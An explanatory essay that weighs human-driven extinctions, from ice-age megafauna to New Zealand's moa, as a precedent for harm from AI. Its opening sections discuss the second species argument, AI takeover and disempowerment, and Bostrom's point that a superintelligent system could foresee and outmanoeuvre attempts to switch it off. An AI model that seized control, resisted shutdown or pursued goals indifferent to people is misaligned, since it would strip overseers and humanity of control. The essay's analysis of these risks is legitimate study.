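# Human-driven species extinctions as a precedent for harm from AI

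## What the argument from species extinction says, and the terms it uses

People have driven many other species extinct, mostly while trying to do something else, such as eat, plant crops, sell furs or settle an island. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) read this record as a warning. They argue that an AI system far more capable than people could end humanity without hating it, if the system pursued some aim of its own that used up what people need and gave the harm too little weight to stop.

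Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers on the debate about superintelligent machines, made the point with three examples. People hunted sea minks to extinction without seeking to exterminate them. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like to eat bacon. Road builders destroy an anthill because it is in the path of a motorway. Eden calls the attitude in all three cases indifference. An indifferent agent harms others while pursuing its own aims, without wanting the harm or giving it enough weight to stop. Eden also suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the stronger party may become. The examples don't establish this, and many people now work hard to keep species alive, even though people are far better equipped than they were two centuries ago.

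The wider record fits the plain claim fairly well. The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed 912 species of plants and animals that died out over the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that most had lived only on isolated islands, where the most frequent cause of extinction was invasive species, including rats, pigs and goats that people had brought with them. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, gives similar causes for extinctions on islands such as Hawaii, which has lost 70% of its land birds: invasive species and the clearing of forests for farmland and towns.

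The terms "invasive species" and "habitat loss" describe what killed the animals, but not what the people responsible intended or how much they knew. People don't clear forests to get rid of snails, but establishing what they intended and knew still requires examining each case.

### The second species argument

The AI version of the warning is the second species argument: AI more capable than people could do to us what people did to other species. The name comes from Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle roughly the whole range of tasks that people can. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, breaks it into steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some comparable and permanent loss.) Slightly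 reworded, they run:

1. Humans dominate other animal species, and have sent some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it, and they get it because they are more cognitively capable.
2. Therefore, if another "species" arrives that outdoes people cognitively, people will no longer control the future, and most of what could have made that future valuable will be lost.
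3. AI will be that species.

The conclusion follows from the last two steps: humans will lose control, and most of the future's value will go with it.

The argument depends heavily on step 2, which makes two claims. The first, loss of control, might follow from what step 1 gives as the source of human dominance. The second, loss of value, also depends on what the new species would do with its control, since a very capable AI that cared about people might leave them well off. Ngo's own version adds a premise about the AIs' goals. It claims that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will be misaligned with ours, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Misaligned goals here are ones that aim at outcomes we would not want and trade off against our own goals.

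Ngo ranked these claims by confidence, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. Ngo was most confident that we will build such AIs, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that the AIs would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be autonomous agents with large goals at all. The two claims Ngo doubted most are both about what AIs would want. The animal record is of limited help with those, because it shows what one very capable species did with the drives it happened to have. Ngo concedes that human success owed something to a relentless drive to survive as well as to intelligence.

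Extinction is a smaller part of the argument than the comparison with lost species might suggest. In the AI Impacts version, it appears only in a parenthesis, as one of the things that dominance has allowed people to do, and the conclusion is about control. Several of the best-known statements of the argument use animals that are still alive.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave one version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He described the "gorilla problem" as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on human decisions. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, restates the problem without the gorilla comparison. Our intelligence gives us power over other species,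 and we are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will have to retain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. In Russell's account, people would lose power by giving a fixed, imperfectly specified objective to a machine competent enough to achieve it. The machine would not need to be conscious or to invent goals of its own.

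In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends much more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do. He then considered the objection that we could always switch off a dangerous machine. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't flicked the off switch on humanity, since they had reasons to. He answered that people are an "intelligent adversary" who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this better than we can.

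That is a claim about being outwitted, and it needs a weaker party that sees the danger and tries to do something about it. Hardly any of the animals that people wiped out were in that position. They fled or fought when someone came for them, but they had no plan against humanity for humanity to see through. Extinct species therefore illustrate the gap in power that worries Russell a good deal better than they illustrate the contest of wits that Bostrom describes. (Neanderthals might be an exception.)

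Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, offered a third variant in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one on the planet and only one can be. His preferred solution was for people and machines to merge. This variant treats people and machines as rivals, which fits poorly with indifference, because rivals pay each other a lot of attention.

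Joseph Carlsmith uses the argument but has reservations about it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) grants that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, but calls the reasoning "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people design the AI they build. The report instead estimates the risk from six premises about AI systems, the incentives to build them and their likely behaviour. Carlsmith initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. In a later essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) reduces the second species argument to one premise and the conclusion "That's scary", and describes it as an intuition pump, meaning a story meant to bring out an intuition rather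 than prove anything. Carlsmith uses it when there is only time for two sentences, and regrets how much a story of conflict between species leaves out, including curiosity and fellow feeling.

### Three meanings of "unintended"

Most of these writers would agree that the harm people did to other species was largely unintended. But "unintended" covers quite different situations, and the comparison with AI changes with each.

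Sometimes nobody foresaw the harm. A ship's crew could bring rats to an island, sail away, and never learn that the rats ate the eggs of a ground-nesting bird. Such a case is weak evidence of indifference, because nobody can tell what the sailors would have done if they had known. The counterpart in AI is a side effect that neither the developers nor the system predicted, and better forecasting might do much to prevent it.

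In other cases people foresaw the harm, didn't want it, and went ahead. Eden's road builders can see the anthill, and fishers who set nets where porpoises swim know that some porpoises will drown. These agents are indifferent in the full sense of the term. More knowledge would not help, because they already know about the harm and don't care enough to stop. A machine of the kind Russell describes could also be indifferent in this sense. It might predict quite accurately what its plan would do to people and still carry it out, because its objective gives no weight to the harm.

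Hunters have also driven species extinct by deliberately killing individual animals, without aiming to eliminate the species. Eden's example is the sea mink. An AI system might likewise act against particular people who were in its way without having any aim that concerned humanity as a whole. Writers who stress that AI need not be malicious can leave the impression that the danger lies only in side effects, but the hunting cases show that deliberate harm to individuals can also lead to extinction.

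A single extinction can involve all of this at once, because the people who contributed to it, possibly thousands of them, may have known different things. A harm that nobody foresaw can also become one that people foresee and accept, once somebody has counted the surviving animals and published the number. In a few cases "unintended" hardly fits, because people wanted the animal gone, at least from their own land. The thylacine, which Tasmanian sheep farmers regarded as a pest, comes closest to an intended extinction.

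### Structural risk and AI takeover

If the extinctions are a precedent, one still has to say for what. Two kinds of AI risk are candidates.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and positions of many actors, so replacing any one of them would change little. The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do wrong, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes and to a single agent to fix, either the malicious user or the careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than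 what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's everyday example is a car crash. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They were afraid that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A different engineer would have faced the same pressures. One crash can't prove that the outcome would have been the same, but it does show the kind of pressure to look for. Their larger example is the First World War, which some historians trace in part to railway timetables that forced states to mobilise quickly and completely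 or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the trains helped cause the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over resources and the future that people cannot win back, by force or otherwise. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, stresses that the systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This excludes cases in which a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, or in which the world becomes too complex for people to steer. A related worry, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no coordinated seizure of power. Bales distinguishes three things people might lose in a takeover. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate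 power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, even to get food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops, even if daily life goes on much as before.

Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. If its goal is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, it has little use for power over people. But if its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how, it has a reason to keep acquiring wealth indefinitely and might come to treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such open-ended goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

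Bales's analysis comes closest to the animal record when it discusses resources. An agent that gathers land, money or factories for its own purposes can leave others without them, even if it has no intentions towards them, because the easily available supply is limited. People did this to whatever lived in the forests they turned into fields. Bales treats extinction as separate from disempowerment but notes that the two are connected. People who care whether humanity continues now make many important decisions, and a civilisation run by AI systems without that concern would lose this protection. Wild animals have only ever had such protection through people who took their side.

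The two readings assign the roles in the comparison differently. If the extinctions are a precedent for AI takeover, AI systems correspond to the hunters and farmers, and humanity corresponds to the animals. The main concerns are then whether developers can give AI systems objectives that leave room for people, and whether anyone would have the power to stop the systems if those objectives turned out wrong. If the extinctions are a precedent for structural risk, the hunters and farmers correspond to companies and governments, which are still run by people. They do damage with AI that few of them want, because each has reason to keep up with the others. The remedies in that case are rules that bind everyone at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what such rules require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what limits to set, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means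 to punish violations. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as one case where states managed this.

A perfectly aligned AI system would not solve the second problem, and a well-drafted agreement between companies might do nothing about a system that had already escaped control. Both readings can also apply at once, since competition may lead somebody to release a badly aligned system. Writers on AI risk have given far more attention to the first reading. Ngo presented the second species argument as a case about takeover and put harmful structural changes in a separate category. He added in 2020 that so few people had examined these changes in depth that arguments about them deserved little credence for the time being. If the animal cases turn out to be mostly structural, then the best-known illustration of the takeover argument is an example of structural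 harm.

### Five questions for each case

The cases differ too much for a general impression of human destructiveness to show which interpretation they support. The same five questions apply to each case.

1. Who acted? It might have been a few families on one island, a government, or thousands of hunters who never met. The more of them there were, and the less it would have mattered if any one had stayed at home, the closer the case comes to structural risk.

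2. What did they want? Meat, land and money are aims that have nothing to do with the species as such. A wish to be rid of the animal is another matter, and it makes the case a poor example of indifference.

3. What did they know? The answer decides which meaning of "unintended" applies, and it may differ between the people who did the killing and the people who bought the meat.

4. Could anyone have stopped it? Somebody may have had the authority and the means to act in time and failed to use them, or there may have been no such person. Where nobody could have stopped it, even people who cared about the species might have made no difference.

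5. What did the capability gap contribute? The capability gap is the difference in power to shape the world between two kinds of agent, whether it comes from individual intelligence, culture, numbers or tools. Sometimes the gap did nearly all the work, as when hunters had weapons that the animal had no defence against. Elsewhere its part was indirect. A rat that eats a bird's eggs is no cleverer than the rats the bird's relatives on the mainland have lived with for ages, and what human ability supplied was the ship.

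## The large mammals of the ice age continents

This is the oldest and largest of the six cases, and the one where human responsibility is most in doubt. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's biggest land animals died out in what are known as the late Quaternary extinctions. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, list 57 species of land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. The mammoths, the giant ground sloths of the Americas and the largest marsupial that ever lived had all died out.

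Megafauna, the usual word for large animals, has no agreed minimum weight. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, counts land vertebrates of 45 kg or more and puts the loss at almost 180 species. Most small mammals survived, and very few species weighing between 1 and 9 kg died out in the same period.

Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, although each lost a species of elephant. Northern Eurasia lost more. North America lost at least 37 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals above 44 kg, about 80% of the total, and South America lost every plant-eater heavier than a tonne. Australia and New Guinea lost nearly all their large mammals. Most of the Australian extinctions happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued in some places until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago.

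### Why many researchers blame people

These dates follow the spread of *Homo sapiens* fairly closely. Svenning and colleagues report that in regions where no earlier human relative had lived, the well-dated extinctions always come around or after the arrival of our species, and that these regions had the most severe losses. Losses were lowest in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived beside humans and their extinct relatives for a very long time. The animals there may have slowly adapted to human hunters, or the most vulnerable species may have already disappeared. Nobody knows what form such an adaptation would have taken.

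Climate change is the only serious rival explanation, and its main weakness is that the animals had survived similar changes before. Glacial periods of about 100,000 years have come and gone for roughly the last million years. Several earlier ones brought larger ice sheets or harsher cooling than the last, and abrupt temperature swings were common in them too. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, then disappeared from both at the end of the last ice age. Earlier climate changes did cause extinctions, among European trees and Atlantic molluscs for instance, but they did not affect large mammals disproportionately. Most of the species lost in the last 50,000 years also lived in temperate or tropical places, where the end of an ice age should have done them little harm.

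Fungal spores in lake mud provide a finer test. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so a fall in their spores marks a fall in the number of animals. At one site in northern Australia the spores drop about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In eastern North America they drop between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas, the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. But at one site in Brazil and another in Peru, the decline overlaps with a change in climate, though Svenning and colleagues point out that the animals had survived many changes just as severe.

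The species that survived also show the pattern. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past population sizes of 139 living species of large mammals from their genomes. More than 90% of the species had declined severely, none had increased significantly, and the heaviest had declined most. The declines began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region, and the researchers found that they tracked the expansion of people, not the climate.

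All this is strong evidence that people contributed to the extinctions, but weaker evidence of how. Svenning and colleagues call the mechanisms less clear than the link between people and the extinctions.

### The case for climate in North America

The best-known recent argument that climate caused the extinctions uses radiocarbon dates from North America. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) reasoned that if hunters were the cause, large animals should have become scarcer as people became more numerous. They used the number of dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many animals or people were alive. Because radiocarbon dates are uncertain, one set of remains is compatible with many slightly different histories. They generated a large sample of these histories, fitted a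 regression to each, and combined the results.

They found no relationship between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, whether they pooled the animals or separated them by type and region. They did find that there were fewer animals in colder periods, using oxygen isotopes in a Greenland ice core to measure climate. They got the same result when they extended the study to cover 20,000 to 10,000 years ago and used a more detailed version of the ice record.

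Stewart and colleagues also point to signs of trouble unrelated to hunting. Bison had lost much of their genetic diversity before people arrived, several surviving animal species became smaller, and a species of spruce died out.

The regression is only as reliable as its measure of population. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had earlier drawn a different conclusion from the same database. Three extinctions appeared linked to hunting, and five fitted climate change better. Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, argued that radiocarbon dates from these millennia cannot be used to estimate population sizes at all, a criticism that partly applies to both studies. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied that they had used Broughton and Weitzel's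 design and data and had still found a significant link with climate. That is a fair point, since a useless measure of animal numbers should not correlate with anything. But the measure of human numbers could be much worse, because the first people on a continent are few and leave little behind.

In *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, Surovell (2026), who had also worked on the critique by Pelton and colleagues, simulated an extinction caused by hunters and the bones and campsites that would survive for archaeologists to find. People and prey lived together for more than 500 years in the simulation. Yet with 30 dated finds of each, the oldest campsite was younger than the youngest animal in more than half of the runs. An archaeologist with the finds from those runs would conclude that the animals had died out before people arrived.

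Quite a few researchers now attribute the extinctions to both people and climate. Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, describe the human contribution as synergistic, meaning that people and climate together did more damage than either would have done alone. Cardini observes that people would still be decisive in that case. Most of these species had survived earlier climate changes, so if hunting made the difference this time, most would have survived without it. This matters more for the comparison with AI than how much each cause contributed, because an agent can cause a death even when the victim was already in difficulty.

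### How much hunting the bones show

Archaeologists who doubt the human explanation often begin with the shortage of kill sites, places where bones and weapons together show that people killed an animal. David Meltzer, Metin Eren and three colleagues renewed this objection in July 2026 in a study of the Clovis people, who lived across North America about 13,000 years ago and made large, finely worked spear points. There are 15 well-documented places where Clovis points lie with the remains of mammoths or their relatives, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*. Meltzer and Eren's team argue that people scavenging an animal that had died naturally could have left the same remains at any of these sites. They accept that Clovis people probably hunted mammoths sometimes, but deny that anyone can show it was routine, and therefore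 that the sites support a human role in the extinctions.

Another team reached almost the opposite conclusion in the same month. Ben Potter, James Chatters and their colleagues examined animal bones from 50 early sites between Alaska and South America. They estimated that 83% to 88% of the food at these sites came from mammoths, ground sloths and other giant plant-eaters, as University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* reports. When the team compared the bones with the animals that should have lived nearby, they found that mammoths dominated the camps despite being rare, while rabbits and mice hardly appeared despite being common. Extinctions also seem to have followed the hunters south. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals that Clovis people hunted were gone by 12,800 years ago, and the last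 South American ground sloths died about 11,600 years ago.

Scavenging remains a problem for the 83% to 88% figure. The team multiplied the number of animals of each species at a site by that species' edible weight, so a mammoth that people found dead and cut a few meals from would count as a whole mammoth. But it is hard to see how people could have lived mainly on rare animals by waiting for them to die.

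The two camps also disagree about how to interpret the bones of an infant from the Anzick site in Montana. Chatters, Potter and others had earlier used the bones' chemistry to estimate that mammoth made up about 40% of the mother's diet, Archaeology reported. The estimate depends partly on a high level of a heavy form of nitrogen, which normally indicates a diet rich in meat. Eren and colleagues reply that nobody could digest so much protein, and that the mother may have eaten maggots, which are also high in this nitrogen, as Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026) explains. Eating maggots would be consistent with scavenging old carcasses.

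The South American evidence became considerably stronger in 2025. In *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America*, Prates, Medina and Perez (2025) found that extinct animals were the main prey there between about 13,000 and 11,600 years ago. These animals, which included giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses, dominated 15 of the 20 collections of bones, according to Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple in the diet*. Researchers had often assumed that they were a minor food, which the paper attributes to lumping together bones from before and after the extinctions.

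The South American extinctions still pose some puzzles. Prates and Perez (2021), in *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, found that the large animals began to decline about 12,900 years ago, when hunters started using a new type of spear point. By then people had probably been on the continent for some 2,500 years without much visible effect. Prates and Perez suggest that the first arrivals were few and had a varied diet. They also ask why the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama and probably the animal that people hunted most, survived. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, a 2026 study of fossils from Argentina, still treats the cause of the extinctions as unsettled.

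Australia had the heaviest losses but has the least direct evidence that people were involved. For decades the best candidate was a deeply cut shin bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia. In 1980, Michael Archer and two colleagues suggested that people had made the cut while butchering the animal. Archer, Akerman and colleagues overturned that reading in *Australia's First Peoples* (2025), using a detailed X-ray scan. The bone has at least nine long cracks that formed as it dried out. A short crack inside the cut runs between two of them and stops at both, so it must have formed later. The cutting probably made the short crack too, so the bone was already dry, and probably a fossil, when somebody cut it. They may have been trying to pull it out of the cave deposit.

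The team reviewed the other Australian candidates and found none convincing. Another researcher had already attributed the marks on a giant marsupial's tooth to quolls, which are small carnivores. Others had offered burnt eggshells as evidence of cooking, but specialists disagree about which bird laid the eggs. Archer and colleagues conclude that no hard evidence shows people hunted these animals, though they do not rule it out. The argument for human responsibility in Australia is decent, but it has to rest on timing and on comparison with other continents.

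### Why light hunting is enough

Hunters could drive a slow-breeding species to extinction by killing slightly more animals than the population could replace, over many generations. The missing kill sites are therefore weaker evidence against hunting as the cause than they would be if extinction had required slaughtering whole herds, in which case archaeologists should have found more remains.

Suppose a herd of 10,000 large animals has plenty of food and can grow by 3% a year, and hunters take 4% a year. (These numbers are made up to show the mechanism.) In the first year the herd gains 300 animals and loses 400, which leaves 9,900. It keeps shrinking by 1% a year, so after *t* years it numbers 10,000 × 0.99^*t*. It loses about 22% over a human generation of 25 years and falls to 50 animals in about 530 years.

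Across the whole period the hunters kill about 40,000 animals, or 75 a year on average. If they had taken 3% instead of 4%, the herd would have stayed at 10,000 indefinitely. The remains of 75 kills a year, spread over a large region for five centuries and then left to rot for 13,000 years, might leave very little for archaeologists to find.

The same calculation explains why large animals fared worst. Big species have few young and space them widely, so they replace their losses slowly. A species able to grow by 14% a year could survive hunters killing 4% of it each year. Its numbers would drop at first, but the survivors would each have more food and raise more young, and the population would settle at roughly 70% of its former size. This may partly explain why the guanaco survived, since it is much smaller than the sloths were and probably bred much faster.

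Hunters who take a fixed percentage of the herd kill fewer animals as it shrinks, which is probably realistic when animals become hard to find. If the hunters kept killing 400 animals every year, the herd would last only about 47 years.

Either version requires the hunters to stay as their prey becomes scarce. Predators that depend on a single prey usually can't exterminate it, because they starve as it becomes scarce and the prey then recovers. When mammoths become rare, people can live on deer, fish or plants, keep up their own numbers, and still kill a mammoth whenever they come across one. Ecologists call this change of diet prey switching, and Prates and colleagues found signs of it in South America. People there began to eat a wider range of foods after about 12,500 years ago, when the large animals had already declined severely, and especially after about 11,600 years ago, when hardly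 any were left. Prey switching also helps to reconcile the diets that Potter and Chatters describe with extinction by hunting, because people who preferred mammoths but could live on other food could outlast them.

Two simulations combine these ideas. The palaeobiologist John Alroy published the better-known one in 2001. He modelled the growth of the first human population in North America alongside 41 species of large plant-eater. He assumed that the human population grew slowly, and that people put limited effort into hunting and killed whatever they happened to meet. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species died out or survived, without any change in climate. Larger animals in the simulation were more likely to die out because they bred more slowly, even though the hunters did not prefer them.

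Surovell's simulation is simpler. It has one human population and one prey species, which is about the size of an extinct North American camel that weighed around 700 kg. It starts with 100 people and 100,000 animals. The human population grows by at most 1% a year and levels off at 10,000. The animals can increase by up to 14% a year when they are scarce, and each person kills 0.75 animals a year. Surovell assumes that people turn to other food as the prey runs out, so the human population never falls.

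The prey dies out 514 years after the people arrive. On these figures, a herd can replace at most 3,500 animals a year, when it is at half its full size. Once there are more than about 4,700 people, they kill more than that each year, so the herd can't recover at any size. Surovell also ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of settings, and the prey died out in 99.1% of them. The exceptions had few people, little hunting, and abundant prey that bred quickly.

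That percentage depends on the model's assumptions and is not the probability that hunters killed off any real species. Surovell designed the model to study extinction by hunting, and its settings assume that people regularly hunted the animal, which Meltzer and Eren question. The model also lets a hunter kill as many animals when 1,000 are left as when there were 100,000. The two simulations do establish that a small human population with stone weapons could have caused the extinctions within a few centuries or a millennium or so. Cardini mentions an estimate that the whole human population of the time may have been at most half that of present-day London, which the simulations suggest was enough.

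### Fire, competition and lost habitat

People might also have harmed these animals in ways other than hunting. They burned vegetation, brought dogs and perhaps diseases, and competed with other predators for prey. Stewart and colleagues describe one version of the hypothesis in which fire, broken-up habitat and disease contributed to the extinctions alongside hunting in North America. Some researchers have proposed fire as a main cause in Australia.

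These routes have less support than hunting. Svenning and colleagues argue that none of them explains why the losses fell so heavily on large animals, or why they happened on so many continents at such different times. A fire that ruins a forest, for example, should harm small animals too. Fires did become more intense in parts of Australia, but the loss of big plant-eaters may have caused this by leaving more vegetation to burn.

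If habitat change had caused the extinctions, the animals should also have gone hungry, but the remains that researchers have examined do not suggest that they did. Young elephants and their relatives mature later when food is short. The tusks of American mastodons, which record the animals' growth, show that they matured earlier and earlier during their last thousand years. Most of the plants they ate still grow in the same regions. The teeth of large extinct carnivores show no sign of a food shortage near the end, which counts against the idea that people starved them out by taking their prey. Competition with people for large animals probably did contribute to the loss of some species that depended on them, such as the big scavenging birds of the Americas.

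The ice age record gives rather little support to the route that Bales described, in which an agent deprives others of the resources they need, because here the resource humans took was the animals themselves.

### What the hunters could have known

People wanted meat, and nothing suggests that they wanted the mammoths gone. The animals they hunted may have meant a good deal to them. Prehistoric artists in many parts of the world mostly drew the largest animals they knew, which Svenning and colleagues take as a sign of respect.

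Whether the hunters could have noticed the decline depends on how fast it happened. If 40 bands share the hunting equally in the worked example above, each kills ten animals in the first year and about eight a year a generation later. Without written records, a hunter would have to distinguish that difference from the effects of good and bad seasons, changes in migration and luck. After a century each band kills fewer than four a year, but nobody who remembers killing ten is still alive. People would grow up thinking of large animals as scarce, and might dismiss their great-grandparents' stories as exaggeration.

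In Surovell's model, by contrast, the herd shrinks slowly for more than four centuries while the human population builds up, and then collapses. About half of the original animals are still alive some 35 years before the last one dies, so anyone who lived through those years would have seen the collapse. It is this steep partly because of the assumption that hunters find the last animals as easily as the first, and a real collapse would probably have been more gradual.

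The fossil record shows both fast and slow declines. Spores of dung fungi fall quickly at some sites and never recover, so people there may well have known that the animals had gone. Across whole continents, the decline was usually much slower. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea of a rapid "blitzkrieg" across the Americas, partly because South American kill sites span about 10,000 years. A band whose valley had emptied could reasonably suppose that the herds had moved, and for a long time it would often have been right. Woolly mammoths survived in northern Siberia and northern North America for thousands of years after most other populations had vanished. Someone would have had to combine reports from an entire continent to know that a species was about to disappear.

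Most of these hunters probably knew only that game was getting harder to find, so their behavior is weak evidence of indifference to extinction. The same is true of the sailors who never learned what their rats did.

Knowledge alone might not have saved the animals. No chief or council had authority over more than a small part of the hunting. The herds were an open-access resource, meaning anyone could harvest them. Mammoths ranged over huge territories, so a band that spared one mostly left it for the next band to kill. Replacing any single band with a more careful one would have changed almost nothing, and in this respect the case is close to structural risk. Extinction did not require much rivalry, though. Bands that never competed for a kill could have caused it if together they killed slightly more animals than the herds could replace.

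The capability gap, by contrast, mattered a great deal. Full-grown mammoths and ground sloths had probably had little to fear from any predator, so in places people had only just reached, they had no reason to be wary of humans. Hunters with spears, traps and fire could kill them from a distance or in groups. Earlier kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, also hunted very large animals successfully, with less advanced tools, but caused no extinctions on this scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to modern humans' denser populations and more developed culture, so the gap was not mainly one of individual intelligence.

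## Moa and other island birds lost to hunting, fire and rats

Researchers know much more about how New Zealand's moa died out than about how mammoths did. People reached New Zealand only about 750 years ago, so radiocarbon dating can place events there to within a few decades. Butchered moa bones are also common at early sites, so there is no dispute over missing kill sites.

Moa were flightless birds related to ostriches and emus. Nine species were alive when people reached New Zealand. They weighed from about 20 to 250 kg, and all of them ate plants. Moa don't seem to have been declining before people arrived, based on radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA from 281 birds in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (Allentoft, Heller and colleagues, 2014). The climate was also fairly stable at the time of settlement, so climate change, the main rival explanation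 for the continental extinctions, is unlikely to explain the loss of the moa.

### A century of hunting

In *A new chronology for the Māori settlement of Aotearoa (NZ)*, Bunbury, Petchey and Bickler (2022) collected 2,254 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites and kept the 1,558 they considered reliable. They concluded that Polynesians settled the North Island between 1250 and 1275 and the South Island between 1280 and 1295. Moa hunting began in the South Island between 1300 and 1320 and stopped between 1400 and 1415.

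Some moa outlived the hunting. In *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) estimated when the last of them died. They started with 653 dates on moa remains and kept the 111 that were precise and recent enough. The youngest known bone is very unlikely to come from the last moa, so they used "sightings methods", which use the spacing of the known records to estimate how long a species probably survived after the latest one. To allow for dating errors, they repeated the estimate on 2,500 simulated versions of the record, much as Stewart and colleagues later did for North America.

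Researchers applied the same methods in reverse to rat droppings and seeds with rat tooth marks to estimate when people had arrived, since the rats came with the settlers. The moa most likely went extinct between 1440 and 1445, about 210 years after settlement, with an uncertainty range of roughly 140 to 350 years.

Most of that uncertainty is about when people arrived. Two gnawed seeds with imprecise dates move the estimate back to the 1230s. When the team reran the analysis as if those dates had been more precise, the estimate moved to about 1260, which agrees better with Bunbury and colleagues.

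Richard Holdaway, Chris Jacomb and their colleagues instead measured the time to extinction from the first evidence of people eating moa. *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (University of Otago, 2014) describes how they dated 93 pieces of moa eggshell from early camps, all later than a volcanic eruption of about 1314. They then used 270 dates on moa from natural deposits to work out when the birds died out. Moa disappeared from the eastern lowlands of the South Island 70 to 80 years after people began to eat them, and from the whole country by about 1425. The two teams' dates for the last moa differ by less than 20 years.

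Nearly all of this evidence is from the South Island. Only four of the 111 dates that Perry and colleagues used came from the North Island, where the chronology is much less certain.

### Why so few people were enough

In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), Holdaway and colleagues estimate that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. At the peak of hunting there were fewer than 1,500, or about one person for every 100 square kilometres. Holdaway and Jacomb argue that small human populations are no longer a reason to rule out people as the cause of the ice age extinctions. That seems right, although mammoths may have been harder to kill than moa.

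Perry and colleagues modelled how much hunting it took to wipe out the moa. Their model starts with 100 settlers and 60,000 moa, which can replace at most about 150 birds a year. If every ten people ate one moa a week, or about five birds per person per year, the settlers would have killed around 500 birds a year. At that rate, thirty people would have killed as many as the moa could replace. With the human population growing by 1% a year, the moa die out within 200 years, according to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014).

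The starting number of moa is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 9,000 to 167,000 birds. But when the researchers doubled the starting number in their model, or doubled how fast the moa could increase, the birds still went extinct within about 190 years.

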